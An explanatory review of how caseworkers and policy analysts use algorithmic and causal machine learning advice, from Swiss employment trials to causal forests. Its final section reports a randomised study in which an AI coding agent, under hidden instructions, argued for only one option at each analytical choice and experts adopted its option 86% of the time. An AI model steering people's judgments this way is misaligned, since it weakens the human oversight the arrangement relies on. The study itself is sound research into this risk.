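The main problem was that caseworkers opened the estimates at all for only 37% of the clients in the treatment group. Twenty-one caseworkers never opened any, while the most active one opened them for 83% of clients. Viewing declined slowly over the trial, and caseworkers made little use of the fortnightly updates. They were more likely to look at the estimates when a client had been unemployed several times in the past two years, which suggests that some used the system for harder cases.

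To study the choice of programme, the researchers compared each client's first recommendation with the first programme the caseworker assigned within 90 days. If the caseworker assigned none in that time, they counted the choice as "no programme". They also calculated recommendations for clients in the comparison group, but nobody in the offices could see these recommendations.

| | Caseworkers with access | Caseworkers without access |
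|---|---|---|
| Clients, excluding Geneva | 16,566 | 14,977 |
| Choice matched the top recommendation | 12% | 12% |
| Choice matched any option in the best set | 29% | 29% |
| Top recommendation, Basel only | 20% | 22% |
| Top recommendation, Bern only | 10% | 9% |

The choices of caseworkers who saw the system's recommendations matched them for 12% of clients, or 29% on the looser measure. The last column shows that the choices of caseworkers who had never seen a recommendation matched just as often, so all of the agreement was coincidence, at least on average. Without this comparison, a reader might conclude that caseworkers had followed the system. The Dane County bail trial needed the same comparison.

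According to the published figures for Bern, caseworkers' choices matched the system's top recommendation for 10% of clients. Randomly reassigning the same programmes among those clients would have produced about the same rate. The system's top recommendation was an active programme for about 90% of clients, but only 35% had received one by the end of 2006.

An average over all clients could still hide an effect on the 37% whose estimates someone opened. Comparing opened with unopened cases directly would be misleading, because caseworkers chose which ones to open. Behncke and colleagues used the random assignment instead:

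$$\text{effect of viewing} = \frac{\text{match rate with access} - \text{match rate without access}}{\text{share of clients whose estimates caseworkers viewed}}$$

If access had raised the match rate from 12% to 14%, for example, the effect of viewing would have been 2/0.37, or about 5 percentage points. This assumes that access changed nothing for clients whose estimates were not opened. That may not hold, since the researchers worried that caseworkers would apply lessons from one client to another, but it hardly matters here because there was no overall difference in match rates.

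For clients already registered when the trial began, the estimated effect of viewing was zero on both measures. For new clients it was slightly negative and not significant. Their estimate on the looser measure was −5 points, and since this was not significant even at the 10% level, its margin of error must be at least about 5 points. A small positive effect is still possible. There is a hint of one in Zürich, where 34% of clients who received some programme got the top recommendation if their caseworker had access, compared with 27% if not. But the researchers tried many definitions in several regions, and one of the estimates in Basel was significantly negative. They found no clear effect on employment either.

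### Unopened estimates and rejected ones

A caseworker who never opens an estimate has not rejected it, so non-use does not show algorithm aversion as psychologists define it. A caseworker who reads "computer training, 6.2 months" and sends the client on a job search course may be showing that aversion, but the computer course may simply have been full.

Most laboratory experiments put the advice on the screen automatically, so they can't test whether people would request it themselves. A policy analyst who would follow a causal forest's estimate 60% of the time in an experiment may never request one at work. For a ministry, that could matter more than how analysts weigh advice they have read.

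The trial did not separate the possible explanations for the Swiss result, although one can be ruled out. Access to the system would have changed nothing if caseworkers had already been choosing what it recommended, but the comparison group's choices were very different from the recommendations.

Behncke and colleagues suspect that caseworkers ignored the estimates because they were overconfident in their own judgement. Caseworkers had poor grounds for trusting their sense of what works, since they rarely learn what happens to clients who leave the register and each sees only a few hundred people. However, nobody measured their confidence. Caseworkers also had no evidence that the system worked, beyond a one-hour introduction. Its estimates came from past records rather than randomised trials, so unrecorded differences between clients could have distorted them. Ignoring the estimates may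 not have harmed clients. The trial can't show whether following the recommendations would have helped, because almost no caseworkers followed them.

Caseworkers also had different aims from those the system was designed for. Around 40% said their main goal for low-skilled clients was to improve the client's personal situation, 35% named long-term reintegration and 25% named rapid reintegration, the goal Swiss law gives most weight. Different aims can explain some departures from the recommendations, as they did for the Virginia judges who were lenient towards young defendants, but they don't easily explain a complete lack of change. Most caseworkers named some form of return to work, and a caseworker who mainly wants a client to feel better should still prefer the more effective of two equally pleasant courses.

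The system's target was arguably unrealistic, because it ignored programme costs and assumed that a place was always free. An office in Bern that followed its recommendations would have had to find active programmes for more than twice as many people. Caseworkers who saw it recommend courses for nine out of ten clients may have concluded that it had little to do with their job.

Weak incentives are the explanation that best fits the low viewing rate. Opening the estimates took time, and nobody rewarded caseworkers for doing so or asked them to justify departing from the recommendations. The researchers suggest paying caseworkers a bonus for following the recommendations during a pilot, which would produce the data needed to learn whether the recommendations work. However, the pilot would not show how caseworkers treat the estimates without a bonus, and it would reward them for following even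 bad recommendations.

Finally, caseworkers may have feared losing their discretion. The government was running the pilot to decide whether to introduce the system nationally, perhaps with more binding recommendations, so a caseworker who disliked that prospect had a reason to let the pilot fail. This explanation is plausible, but the trial produced no direct evidence for it.

The trial also had no group that received the same estimates presented as a colleague's advice or as an ordinary table of evaluation results, and caseworkers might have ignored those too. The trial does show that individual effect estimates, offered to officials as optional information, can fail to have a detectable influence on their choices.

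### The systems that Canada and Georgia abandoned

Canada had tried something similar in the 1990s. *Targeting Reemployment Services in Canada* (Colpitts and Smith, 2002) describes the Service and Outcome Measurement System, which held records on more than ten million people. A counsellor could enter a client's social insurance number, press a button labelled "What Works Best Solution", and see which of about 25 services would most improve that client's earnings or employment.

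Staff first saw a prototype, then called the Client Monitoring System, just after the federal government had announced 25,000 job cuts, 5,000 of them in their own department. Most people in the focus groups could imagine using an improved version. About 5% were opposed in principle, and about a third feared that it would replace them.

The statistics were a problem as well. Early versions recommended the same service to as many as 70% of clients, and the recommendation changed depending on whether the model was predicting earnings, weeks of work or savings in benefits. Later versions distinguished between clients better, but with confidence intervals so wide that nobody could say which service was best. The developers narrowed the intervals in early 2000. That May, the department wiped the database after the privacy commissioner objected to how much information it held. (Behncke and colleagues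 date the deletion to 2002.)

Privacy concerns finally ended the Canadian project. Staff resistance, which Swiss researchers cite as a main reason for its failure, clearly slowed it. But for most of its existence the system couldn't do what its button was supposed to do, so a counsellor would have been right to distrust it in 1997.

Georgia's Frontline Decision Support System did not get beyond a pilot in two career centres in early 2001. According to *Frontline Decision Support System (FDSS) Prototype Deployed*, an account by its developer, the Upjohn Institute, the state then installed a new mainframe just as a recession pushed up benefit claims. Staff were working nights and weekends to register claimants, and new senior managers had other priorities. The developer has an interest in blaming circumstances, but Behncke and colleagues give a similar account and add that the official who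 had championed the system had left. Nobody evaluated the system's effects, so the case is not evidence that staff rejected its advice. Its referral module was also a weaker guide than the Swiss one, because it identified the services that most often preceded a job among similar clients, whether or not those services had helped.

Targeting did better in a Michigan programme for welfare recipients, where staff had less say. Researchers compared targeted with random referrals to services and found that targeting improved employment enough to justify its cost. The pilot tested what happens when clients follow the model's referrals, which was not possible in the Swiss trial.

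### Targeting by risk in Austria and Sweden

Most employment services that use statistics predict risk but only assume what effects programmes will have. Austria's planned system sorted jobseekers by their predicted chances of finding work. The employment service proposed to move resources from people with low prospects to people with medium prospects, assuming that programmes would help the second group more.

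The theory doesn't seem to hold. Eppel, Huemer and colleagues (2025) found in *Statistical Profiling as a Targeting Tool* that employment programmes had a stronger impact on people with low prospects than on those with medium prospects, and that training was not consistently less effective for the low-prospects group. A later version, *Algorithmic Profiling*, is more cautious. It finds no systematic evidence that programmes work less well for people with low prospects, and concludes that moving the money would not bring the expected gains.

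The Austrian system was stopped before this mistake could happen at scale. The data protection authority ruled against it in August 2020, and the employment service had to delete its data. Eurofound's *Austrian court BVwG rules public employment service AMS algorithm complies with GDPR* (2025) reports that on 1 September 2025 a federal court found the system had been lawful and confirmed that advisers had kept full authority over decisions. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* describes the project as definitively over despite the ruling.

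Sweden uses a risk algorithm, and its caseworkers always see the recommendation. In *Prediction versus Discretion*, Rambjer (2025) studied 130,705 decisions that 892 caseworkers made in 2022 about whether jobseekers should search on their own or join a job search assistance programme. To override the recommendation, caseworkers needed a committee's approval to put someone in the programme and had to record a reason to keep someone out. They departed from the recommendation in 13.5% of cases on average.

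The Swedish agreement rate of 86.5% isn't comparable with the Swiss compliance rate, although it looks far higher. The Swedish algorithm recommended independent search for 91% of people, and caseworkers chose it for 87%. Random choices in those proportions would agree about 81% of the time, so the actual rate is only modestly higher than chance. Some of the agreement also comes from the data, because Rambjer had to infer many decisions and counted a recommendation of job search assistance as accepted unless the caseworker had recorded otherwise.

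Caseworkers' departures from the algorithm did not improve results. This was not a trial, but the booking system assigned clients to caseworkers more or less at random, so caseworkers can be compared with one another and with the algorithm. Among people whom caseworkers left to search alone, 1.3 percentage points fewer found full-time work within six months than if the algorithm had chosen the same number of people. Caseworkers were therefore slightly worse at reserving programmes for those who needed them. Only about 20% of caseworkers did better than the algorithm on this measure.

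Clients of caseworkers who departed more often found less work overall. They should have found more if those caseworkers were passing over people in greater need to give places to the people who would gain most. These caseworkers may differ in other ways, such as how well they choose among programmes, though Rambjer found little sign of that.

### A second Swiss trial, with predictions of unemployment

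The most recently published trial is also Swiss. Arni and Körtner (2026), in *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, analyse an experiment in the canton of Fribourg that covered 3,183 jobseekers and 86 caseworkers between October 2013 and February 2014. An algorithm predicted how long each new client would stay unemployed, but it did not estimate the effect of any programme. The canton wanted caseworkers to spot people at risk of long-term unemployment and help them early.

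Caseworkers filled in a questionnaire about each client and made their own prediction, then saw the algorithm's prediction for a random half of their clients. The researchers in 2005 had rejected this design. Its advantage is that it allows each caseworker's decisions with the algorithm's prediction to be compared with the same caseworker's decisions without it.

These caseworkers did respond, but in the wrong direction. They became more likely to schedule a second meeting within a month for clients with short predicted spells of unemployment. Those clients then left unemployment sooner, and there was no sign that they took worse jobs. Clients with long predicted spells got no extra attention, and caseworkers barely changed which programmes they assigned to anyone.

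Arni and Körtner think that caseworkers were protecting their reputations. If the algorithm predicts 60 days and the client is still unemployed after 200, a supervisor may blame the caseworker, whereas a prediction of 300 days gives the caseworker an excuse. They note that caseworkers without a prediction did not give more meetings to clients they themselves expected to leave quickly, so a general preference for easy cases probably does not explain the effect. The effect was also strongest when the caseworker and the algorithm both predicted a short spell, which would have made the target seem achievable. But this explanation depends on supervisors having looked at the predictions. Caseworkers may instead have thought that an extra meeting would do more good for someone close to finding a job, and the researchers did not ask them about this.

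The comparison may also overstate how much the predictions increased the total amount of help. Caseworkers have limited hours, so extra meetings for clients with a favourable prediction may have taken time from clients in the comparison half.

Ignoring these predictions would often have been sensible. They explained less than 1% of the variation in how long people stayed unemployed, while the caseworkers' own guesses explained 3.3%. Caseworkers had also largely refused to fill in the questionnaire until supervisors made it nearly compulsory. Pressure from supervisors got them to use the system, which nobody had managed in 2005, but could not ensure that they used it for the clients it was meant to help.

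## A causal forest applied to Australia's school leaving age

Swiss caseworkers had to place one client at a time, but policy analysts more often advise on a rule for everyone, such as the age at which teenagers may leave school. In *Transparency Challenges in Policy Evaluation with Causal Machine Learning*, Rehill and Biddle (2023) used a causal forest to study a hypothetical change in Australia's school leaving age, mainly to see how much an analyst could learn about how the model worked. They also suggested that such models might bias their users more than regression does.

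### How a causal forest estimates an effect

The method first uses one model to predict each person's years of education and another to predict their income. Both models use background variables such as sex, date of birth and parents' occupations. Each prediction comes only from decision trees trained without that person's data.

The software then subtracts the predictions from the real figures. Suppose the models predict 12 years of education and an income of $55,000 for a woman who has 13 years and earns $61,000. She has one more year of education and earns $6,000 more than is usual for people with her background. Comparing these differences instead of the raw figures removes the part of the link between education and income that comes from recorded background.

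Next, the software grows trees that separate people by the size of the effect. In symbols, it looks for a function $\tau$ that makes this approximation as close as possible:

$$Y_i - \hat{m}(X_i) \approx \tau(X_i)\,[W_i - \hat{e}(X_i)]$$

Here $Y_i$ is person $i$'s income, $W_i$ is their years of education and $X_i$ is their background. The predicted income and education are $\hat{m}(X_i)$ and $\hat{e}(X_i)$, and $\tau(X_i)$ is the effect of one more year of education on income for people with that background. A causal tree might split men from women if an extra year raises men's incomes by more, whereas an ordinary decision tree would split high earners from low earners.

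A group can appear to gain a lot just by luck, and a tree built to find large differences will tend to pick out such groups. *Visible or Covert?* (2026), a study of ticket inspectors that also uses a causal forest, describes the usual safeguard, called honesty. One part of the data is used to choose the splits and a separate part to estimate the effects, so the luck that influenced the choice of a group does not also inflate its estimate.

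### A weighted average of three people

In the last step, the forest serves as a measure of similarity. Rehill and Biddle give the estimate for someone with characteristics $x$ as a weighted average:

$$\hat{\tau}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K(X_i - x)\,\hat{\Gamma}_i$$

Here $n$ is the number of people in the data. The weight $K(X_i - x)$ increases with how often person $i$ lands in the same final group of a tree as someone with characteristics $x$. The weights average 1. The last term, $\hat{\Gamma}_i$, is person $i$'s effect score.

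The score is easiest to follow when the treatment is a yes or a no, such as staying at school for an extra year. It starts with the predicted income gain from staying and corrects it using the person's actual income. For someone who stayed, the software takes actual income minus predicted income, divides it by the predicted chance of staying, and adds the result. For someone who left, it divides the same difference by the predicted chance of leaving and subtracts the result. People who made an unusual choice for their background get a larger correction for the same difference, because the data contain few others like them.

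Here are three invented people.

| Person | Stayed? | Chance of staying | Predicted income if stayed | Predicted income if left | Real income | Effect score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 60% | $60,000 | $54,000 | $63,000 | 6,000 + 3,000/0.6 = $11,000 |
| B | No | 50% | $58,000 | $53,000 | $54,000 | 5,000 − 1,000/0.5 = $3,000 |
| C | Yes | 80% | $50,000 | $48,000 | $46,000 | 2,000 − 4,000/0.8 = −$3,000 |

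Suppose the forest has ten trees, and a teenager of interest lands in the same final group as A alone in five of them, B alone in four and C alone in one. The weights are then 1.5, 1.2 and 0.3, and the estimate is

$$\frac{1.5 \times 11{,}000 + 1.2 \times 3{,}000 + 0.3 \times (-3{,}000)}{3} = \$6{,}400$$

The plain average of the three scores is about $3,670. A single score is mostly noise and becomes informative only when averaged over many people, so C's score does not mean that school cost C $3,000. In large samples, the scores are right on average if either the income predictions or the predicted chances of staying are right. The treatment in the Australian study was the number of years of education, so its scores estimate the effect of one more year.

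### Who chooses the subgroups

An analyst could study the same question with a regression that includes a term for each difference of interest. An invented result might be

$$\text{income} = 7{,}000 \times \text{years} - 3{,}000 \times \text{years} \times \text{female} + \text{other terms}$$

A reader can easily see that an extra year of school is worth $7,000 to men and $4,000 to women, and the standard error of the $3,000 gap indicates whether it could be due to chance. But the analyst had to think of checking whether the effect differed by sex. The Australian study had 34 background variables, which form 561 pairs. An analyst who tested every pair at the 5% level would find about 28 that appeared to matter, even if none did.

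| | Regression with chosen interaction terms | Causal forest |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the subgroups | The analyst | An algorithm, using variables the analyst supplies |
| What a reader can see directly | The size of each difference and its standard error | An estimate for any set of characteristics, but no general rule |
| What it can miss | Any difference the analyst left out | Differences in small groups |
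| Unrecorded causes of both education and income | Bias the estimate | Bias the estimate |

IZA World of Labor's *Machine learning for causal inference in economics* describes a welfare experiment in Connecticut in which earlier methods could not confirm what economic theory predicted about people's willingness to work. A causal forest, which is more flexible, found much more variation between people in the same data, and the results supported the theory. Rehill and Biddle think governments are well placed to benefit from this flexibility because they often have large datasets and little theory about who gains from a programme.

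However, the forest needs the same causal assumptions as the regression. *A Practical Guide to Implement Modified Causal Forests* (2026), from the Evaluation Directorate of the federal ministry Employment and Social Development Canada (ESDC), lists four. The data must record everything that affects both treatment and outcome. They must also include both treated and untreated people of each kind. One person's treatment must not affect another person's outcome, and the treatment must not affect the background variables.

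A higher school leaving age could easily break these assumptions. Both methods could overstate the effect of school if the survey doesn't record teenagers' ambition. If every teenager stays an extra year, employers may also value that year less. An analyst who adds current occupation as a background variable will hide part of the effect, because education helps to determine occupation. This mistake is easier to make with a forest, because the analyst can include hundreds of variables without thinking about each one.

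### The Australian estimate

Rehill and Biddle used the 2021–22 wave of a national household survey called HILDA, with 15,360 people. They kept 34 of nearly 7,000 variables, because most of the others could be results of education. The final model had 50,000 trees.

They estimated that one more year of education raises income by $5,753 on average, with a standard error of $316 (a 95% confidence interval of about $5,130 to $6,370). They present the analysis as a demonstration and say the data probably lack important causes of both education and income, since the usable variables mostly describe family background. The confidence interval does not account for any bias from these missing variables.

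The average is also a poor guide to the policy's effect, because it includes people who went to university, while a higher leaving age would affect only teenagers who would otherwise have left school earlier. An analyst would therefore want the forest's estimates for people like those teenagers, and some understanding of where the estimates come from.

### What the explanation tools revealed

Rehill and Biddle tried several ways to find this out. One was SHAP, the tool that the European employment agency used to explain risk ratings. Applied to a causal forest, SHAP takes the gap between one person's estimated effect and the average effect, and attributes a share of it to each background variable. It linked larger effects with being male, being middle-aged and having parents in high-status occupations. For one man born in 1963, the estimated effect was almost double the average, mostly because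 of his age and sex. Having left home at 15 lowered the estimate slightly.

SHAP assumes that a model adds up predictions from its trees, but this forest uses its trees to set weights. The people who maintain the leading causal forest software have questioned whether SHAP suits this kind of forest. Rehill and Biddle also had to run SHAP on a forest of 1,000 trees built with different software, so the explanations describe a somewhat different model from the one that produced the $5,753.

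A simpler tool, variable importance, counts how often the trees split on each variable and gives more weight to splits near the top. Date of birth received 52% of the total and sex 8%. The data included six codings of father's occupation, which together received nearly 10%. The highest of the six received 5%, so an analyst reading down the list would probably conclude that sex mattered more than father's occupation.

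Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander origin ranked last, with an importance of 0.000. That isn't good evidence that education benefits Indigenous and other Australians equally, because splitting off a small group does little to improve a tree, even if the group's members differ a lot from everyone else. The ranking could badly mislead an official who wanted to know whether the policy would narrow or widen the gap between these groups.

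The most familiar output came from a best linear projection, which regresses the effect scores on a few chosen variables. An extra year of education was worth about $2,950 less to women than to men. People born ten years later gained about $475 less per year of education. The age result conflicts with the SHAP values, which indicate that effects are largest in middle age. A straight line can show only that effects rise or fall with age, so an analyst who saw just the projection would think the oldest people had gained the most.

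None of these tools shows why the effects differ. Women and men, for example, also differ in the jobs they do and in how parenthood affects their earnings. The Canadian guide partly addresses this problem by comparing groups after balancing their other characteristics. In its invented data, the training course raised women's quarterly earnings by 566 more than the average participant's, and by 700 more after balancing. For participants from outside Europe, balancing reduced the gap from 140 to 63, and it was no longer statistically significant, so other characteristics probably accounted for much of it.

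An analyst can also easily find a convincing explanation for a difference in either direction. In the school study, people whose fathers had higher-status jobs gained more from education, perhaps because well-connected families help their children use their qualifications. Rehill and Biddle later estimated the effect of a bachelor's degree instead, found the opposite pattern in the SHAP values, and suggested that a degree does more for people from lower-status families. Both results could be right, since a degree is a different treatment from one more year of education, but an analyst who had seen only one of them would have had little reason to doubt it.

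Rehill and Biddle also checked the model by shuffling the data, which should bring the estimated effect close to zero. When they randomly reassigned education among people, the estimate fell to $9. When they shuffled incomes instead, it was −$716, with a standard error of $535, which is not significantly different from zero. These checks can expose some faults in the prediction models, but they can't detect a missing variable such as ambition. Shuffling education also breaks its link with ambition, so the estimate would fall to about zero even if ambition had biased the original.

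### Replacing 50,000 trees with one

People may not be able to follow 50,000 trees, so an analyst could give them a single tree instead. They could trace it from top to bottom, as could members of the public who want to challenge a decision. But the single tree's estimates differed from the full forest's by more than 50% on average, which Rehill and Biddle consider an unacceptable loss. In their later analysis of bachelor's degrees, the average difference was 107%.

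These percentages measure disagreement with the large forest, since nobody knows the true effects. They also exaggerate differences that hardly matter. If the forest estimates a gain of $100 and the tree estimates $300, the error is 200%, though no sensible policy would depend on a $200 difference.

An analyst can get a better single tree through distillation, which means training the tree to imitate the forest's estimates. *Distilling interpretable causal trees from causal forests* (2024) develops the technique for this purpose. In the school study, the distilled tree did roughly as well as a forest of 100 trees. On the measure of fit that the forest uses in training, it recovered about 90% of the fit lost by moving to a single tree.

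How much accuracy an analyst needs also depends on the decision. Cockx and two colleagues (2019) used a causal forest to study training for unemployed people in Belgium. In their simulations, assigning each person to the programme with the highest estimated gain for them increased time in work by up to 20% over 30 months. A rule from one shallow decision tree achieved about 70% of that improvement. A tree can assign people well even if it estimates effects badly, because assignment only requires ranking the options correctly. The simulated gains depend on the forest's estimates, so the real gains may be smaller.

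Other researchers are trying to find readable patterns directly. *From Tokens to Policy* (2026) combines satellite images with data from anti-poverty programmes in Uganda and Ghana to explain who benefits, in terms a policymaker can read. But a readable explanation doesn't guarantee good judgement. In the apartment-price experiments, seeing a model's coefficients made people worse at correcting its mistake.

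### The argument that complexity and novelty will bias users

Rehill and Biddle argue that causal machine learning could bias its users more than regression does because it is more complex and less familiar. They draw on Jennifer Logg's idea of a "theory of machine", a person's understanding of how an algorithm reaches its answers. People judge a colleague's advice partly by imagining how the colleague arrived at it. Someone who can't do this for a causal forest may see it as powerful, objective technology and give its estimates too much weight. Rehill and Biddle accept that people might instead distrust the forest for the same reason.

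In a companion paper, *Fairness Implications of Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation with Machine Learning Methods*, Rehill and Biddle (2023) describe two ways this could harm policy. One is that, because the software can adjust for so many variables, analysts may use it on whatever data they have instead of running a trial or finding a natural experiment. The resulting estimate could be worse than none, since officials who know they lack evidence can at least look for it elsewhere.

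Another risk is that officials who see a separate estimate for every kind of person may start restricting a programme to those with the largest gains, even if the differences are trivial or wrong. The forest's standard errors make this more likely because they leave out errors in the initial predictions of treatment and outcome, so the differences appear more certain than they are. People can also gain less because they are disadvantaged. In Niger, cash transfers helped very poor people more when delivered by mobile phone. People in places without phone coverage would gain less from such a scheme, but that is not a good reason to exclude them.

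Rehill and Biddle also worry about responsibility gaps, in which a system causes harm that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. Suppose a ministry closes a course to women over 50 because a causal forest estimated that they gain nothing from it, and the estimate is wrong. The minister relied on the analyst, who relied on the software, and neither could have traced the error. In the worst case, a government might choose an opaque method to avoid blame for an unpopular decision.

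The size of this gap depends on what the officials used. If they saw only the best linear projection, an investigator can reconstruct the evidence behind their decision from that projection. If they studied hundreds of SHAP charts, the investigator has to work out which patterns they noticed and which they took for causes. Tools that help officials learn more from a forest can therefore make it harder to hold them to account.

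All of this is argument, since neither paper tested how analysts or officials respond to a causal forest. The evidence they cite about people comes from predictive systems. In the fairness paper, Rehill and Biddle say there is no evidence either way on whether these methods cause a specific harm in practice, and they call for experiments comparing causal machine learning with traditional quantitative methods.

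The demand-forecasting experiment is probably the strongest support from elsewhere. People relied more on a supposed neural network than on an average, but the follow-up found no such difference in reliance between a simple method and a more complex one.

There are also good reasons to expect the opposite. An analyst who has used regression for twenty years may accept a regression table out of habit but question a forest because it is new. The economists who misread a one-variable regression were using the most familiar tool in their field. Officials must also defend their decisions in public, and IZA World of Labor warns that recommendations from opaque models may meet scepticism or resistance. The Swiss caseworkers had effect estimates for each client but usually did not open them.

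Complexity and novelty could also have opposite effects. Analysts may rely too much on a complex model because it is hard to check, but they may check a model more when it is new. If so, they might be wary of causal forests at first and rely on them too much later, once the software is routine but no easier to understand.

### Government use by 2026

In 2023, Rehill and Biddle knew of only one government that had used causal machine learning. The education directorate of the Australian Capital Territory had worked with academics to estimate how high-school students' wellbeing affected their later results. Academic studies that applied the method to government programmes were much more common, and still are, but they don't show that a government has adopted it. For example, in *The Heterogeneous Effects of Active Labour Market Policies in Switzerland*, Mascolo, Bearth and colleagues (2024)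 found small average gains from a temporary wage subsidy and losses from basic courses.

Canada had already done so. ESDC's *Gender-Based Analysis Plus Exploratory Evaluation Study on Selected Labour Market Programs* (2023) used a modified causal forest, a version designed to deal better with differences between participants and non-participants. It examined how the effects of training and wage subsidies varied by sex in combination with characteristics such as age, disability and immigration status. Male recent immigrants claiming unemployment benefits had the largest earnings gains from wage subsidies, but most differences between women and men were not statistically significant.

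ESDC found that the causal forest needed large samples, and for smaller programmes it continued to recommend matching, which compares participants with similar non-participants. The two methods gave slightly different results for some programmes, and the evaluators said that explaining why would take further work. This caution is some evidence that officials will not simply defer to a new technique, though specialist evaluators are likely to be more careful than the people who read their reports.

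Those readers will need to be careful with individual estimates. *Heterogeneous causal effects of labour market programs* (Handouyahia, Rikhi and colleagues, 2024) reports the ministry's estimates for a training programme that raised employment by an average of 4 percentage points. About 82% of the individual estimates were positive. Training may not have harmed the other 18% of participants, because estimates with a standard error of about 4.4 points would fall below zero 18% of the time even if the true effect were 4 points for everyone. The estimated effect of 8 points for participants over 55 is a safer basis for policy because it pools many people.

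By February 2026 the method was becoming part of the ministry's normal work. ESDC's *Cost-benefit analysis for labour market programs* (2026) says that the ministry previously used matching and more recently started using the modified causal forest. The ten-step guide from the same month comes from a workshop that taught the method. Both documents are about evaluating whole programmes. Neither describes caseworkers using the estimates to choose a programme for a client, as in the Swiss trial.

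Governments often do not publish their internal analysis, so it is harder to say how common this is elsewhere. The British government's guide to evaluation, the Magenta Book, now covers AI in general. According to the *Summary of Magenta Book Updates* (2026), the May 2026 revision lists AI's "black box" nature among its main risks, tells evaluators to disclose their use of AI, and makes human evaluators responsible for interpreting the findings. That last safeguard works only if evaluators can tell a good estimate from a bad one, and Rehill and Biddle's case study suggests that the available tools give them limited help.

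## Causal analysts working with an AI agent that favoured one option

British guidance makes human evaluators responsible for interpreting findings that AI helped to produce. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the assumption behind such arrangements, which is that the agent writes the code and runs the numbers while the expert decides what to measure and how to read ambiguous evidence. *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested this assumption. Fifty causal inference practitioners analysed data with an AI agent, and a coin flip secretly determined which option the agent would favour at each important choice. On the analytical choices, the practitioners ended up with the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

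### Five decisions about a farm programme

Participants acted as lead analyst for Greenfields, an invented farming cooperative that subsidised advice for farms that chose to enrol. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, the board had to extend the programme to every farm or end it, and wanted a productivity gain of about 3–4%. Participants received observational data rather than results from a randomised trial, and had to submit an estimate, a confidence interval and a recommendation.

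The analysts worked for about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They faced four analytical decisions before the recommendation. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists these decisions and the recommendation.

| Decision | Options | Why analysts might differ |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per operating cost | Extra spending may or may not count against the programme |
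| Comparison method | Levels adjustment, or difference-in-differences | Each method rests on a different assumption |
| Farms covered | Full membership, or enrolled farms | The board is deciding for everyone, but only enrolled farms received advice |
| Weighting | Per farm, or by production | The board may care about the typical member or about total output |
| Recommendation | Roll out, or discontinue | The estimate may be close to the threshold |

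A competent analyst could defend either levels adjustment or difference-in-differences. Levels adjustment compares the productivity of enrolled farms with that of similar farms outside the programme. If the enrolled farms were already better in some way nobody recorded, this method attributes their advantage to the programme. Difference-in-differences compares how much each group's productivity changed, which removes any fixed advantage but assumes that both groups would have changed equally without the programme.

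The agent's preference, which Herdağdelen and colleagues call its lean, came from hidden instructions. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the paper, explains that the agent had to argue honestly, could not falsify data, and had to drop its preference if the data clearly contradicted it. Its influence came from "making the case for only one option", and it rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other.

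### Measuring deference when neither option is wrong

A researcher can't count over-reliance when neither option is wrong. The coin flips make another measure possible. Call the share of participants who choose option A when the agent favours A $a$, and the share who choose A when the agent favours B $b$. The effect of the lean is $a - b$. If the agent favours each option equally often, the share of choices that agree with it is

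$$\frac{a + (1 - b)}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{a - b}{2}$$

Herdağdelen and colleagues estimated an effect of 72 percentage points. Adding half of that to 50% gives 86% agreement, so the two headline figures are the same finding. An option's popularity alone does not affect either figure. If every analyst insisted on difference-in-differences whatever the agent favoured, $a$ and $b$ would be equal, the effect would be zero and agreement would be 50%.

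If nobody reacted against the agent, 72% of the choices would have been different had the coin toss made the agent favour the other option. The remaining 28% would have been the same either way, and half of those matched the option the agent favoured by chance.

A large effect doesn't show that participants were wrong to defer. Someone with no opinion about weighting makes no error by accepting a fair argument for counting each farm equally. But the choice then depends on which option the agent happens to favour, and the person signing the report may not know that. The trial also can't distinguish participants who were persuaded from those who just went along.

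The result also does not show that analysts defer more to software than to people, because the coin flips only decided which option the agent favoured and so do not compare an agent with a human colleague. KIberblick compares the result with anchoring and points out that the first proposal in a meeting between people has the same effect.

### Switching sides and making the recommendation

The researchers had registered four estimates.

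| Effect of the agent's lean on | Percentage points | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| The option chosen in the four analytical decisions | +72 | < 0.001 |
| The final recommendation | +17 | 0.069 |
| Recommending a policy that conflicts with one's own estimate | +23 | 0.110 |
| Abandoning a side already taken | +53 | < 0.001 |

When participants had already taken a side and the agent favoured the other, they switched 60% of the time. The 53-point effect implies that they switched about 7% of the time when the agent agreed with them. In the aircraft experiments, people changed at most about a quarter of their answers, but the advisers there gave no arguments and often agreed with the participant's first answer.

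The 60% also probably rests on few cases. Fifty people made 200 analytical decisions, and KIberblick reports that the agent stated its preference first in 77% of them. The participant could have spoken first in the remaining 46 or so, and the agent would have disagreed in about half of those. In 39% of decisions, participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The 86% therefore comes mostly from people who had not yet formed a view, and less often from experts who gave one up.

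The data are inconclusive about the direct effect on the recommendation. With about 25 people in each randomly assigned group, a simple comparison of recommendations has a margin of error of about 27 points, so the data are compatible with either no effect or a large one. The 23-point estimate, which concerns people who, for instance, found a gain of 6% and still recommended ending the programme, is also inconclusive.

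### How analytical choices can settle a recommendation

An agent can influence the recommendation without arguing for it, because choices made earlier in the analysis determine the estimate. Suppose a cooperative has 90 small farms and 10 large ones, and the large farms together produce as much as all the small ones. Productivity on farms outside the programme was 100 before the programme began and 102 afterwards. Enrolled farms of both sizes started at 102, but the small ones rose to 109 and the large ones only to 104.

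Levels adjustment compares the final figures, giving a gain of 7 points for small farms and 2 for large ones. Difference-in-differences subtracts the 2-point rise outside the programme from the rises inside it, giving gains of 5 and 0. Counting each farm equally gives small farms 90% of the weight, while weighting by production gives them half. Suppose also that the advice leads farms to spend 2% more, which takes about 2 points off any gain in yield per operating cost. For simplicity, the example assumes that enrolled farms are typical of the membership, so it doesn't matter which farms the analyst covers.

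| Outcome and method | Each farm counts equally | Farms weighted by production |
|---|---|---|
| Yield per hectare, levels adjustment | 6.5%: roll out | 4.5%: roll out |
| Yield per hectare, difference-in-differences | 4.5%: roll out | 2.5%: discontinue |
| Yield per operating cost, levels adjustment | 4.5%: roll out | 2.5%: discontinue |
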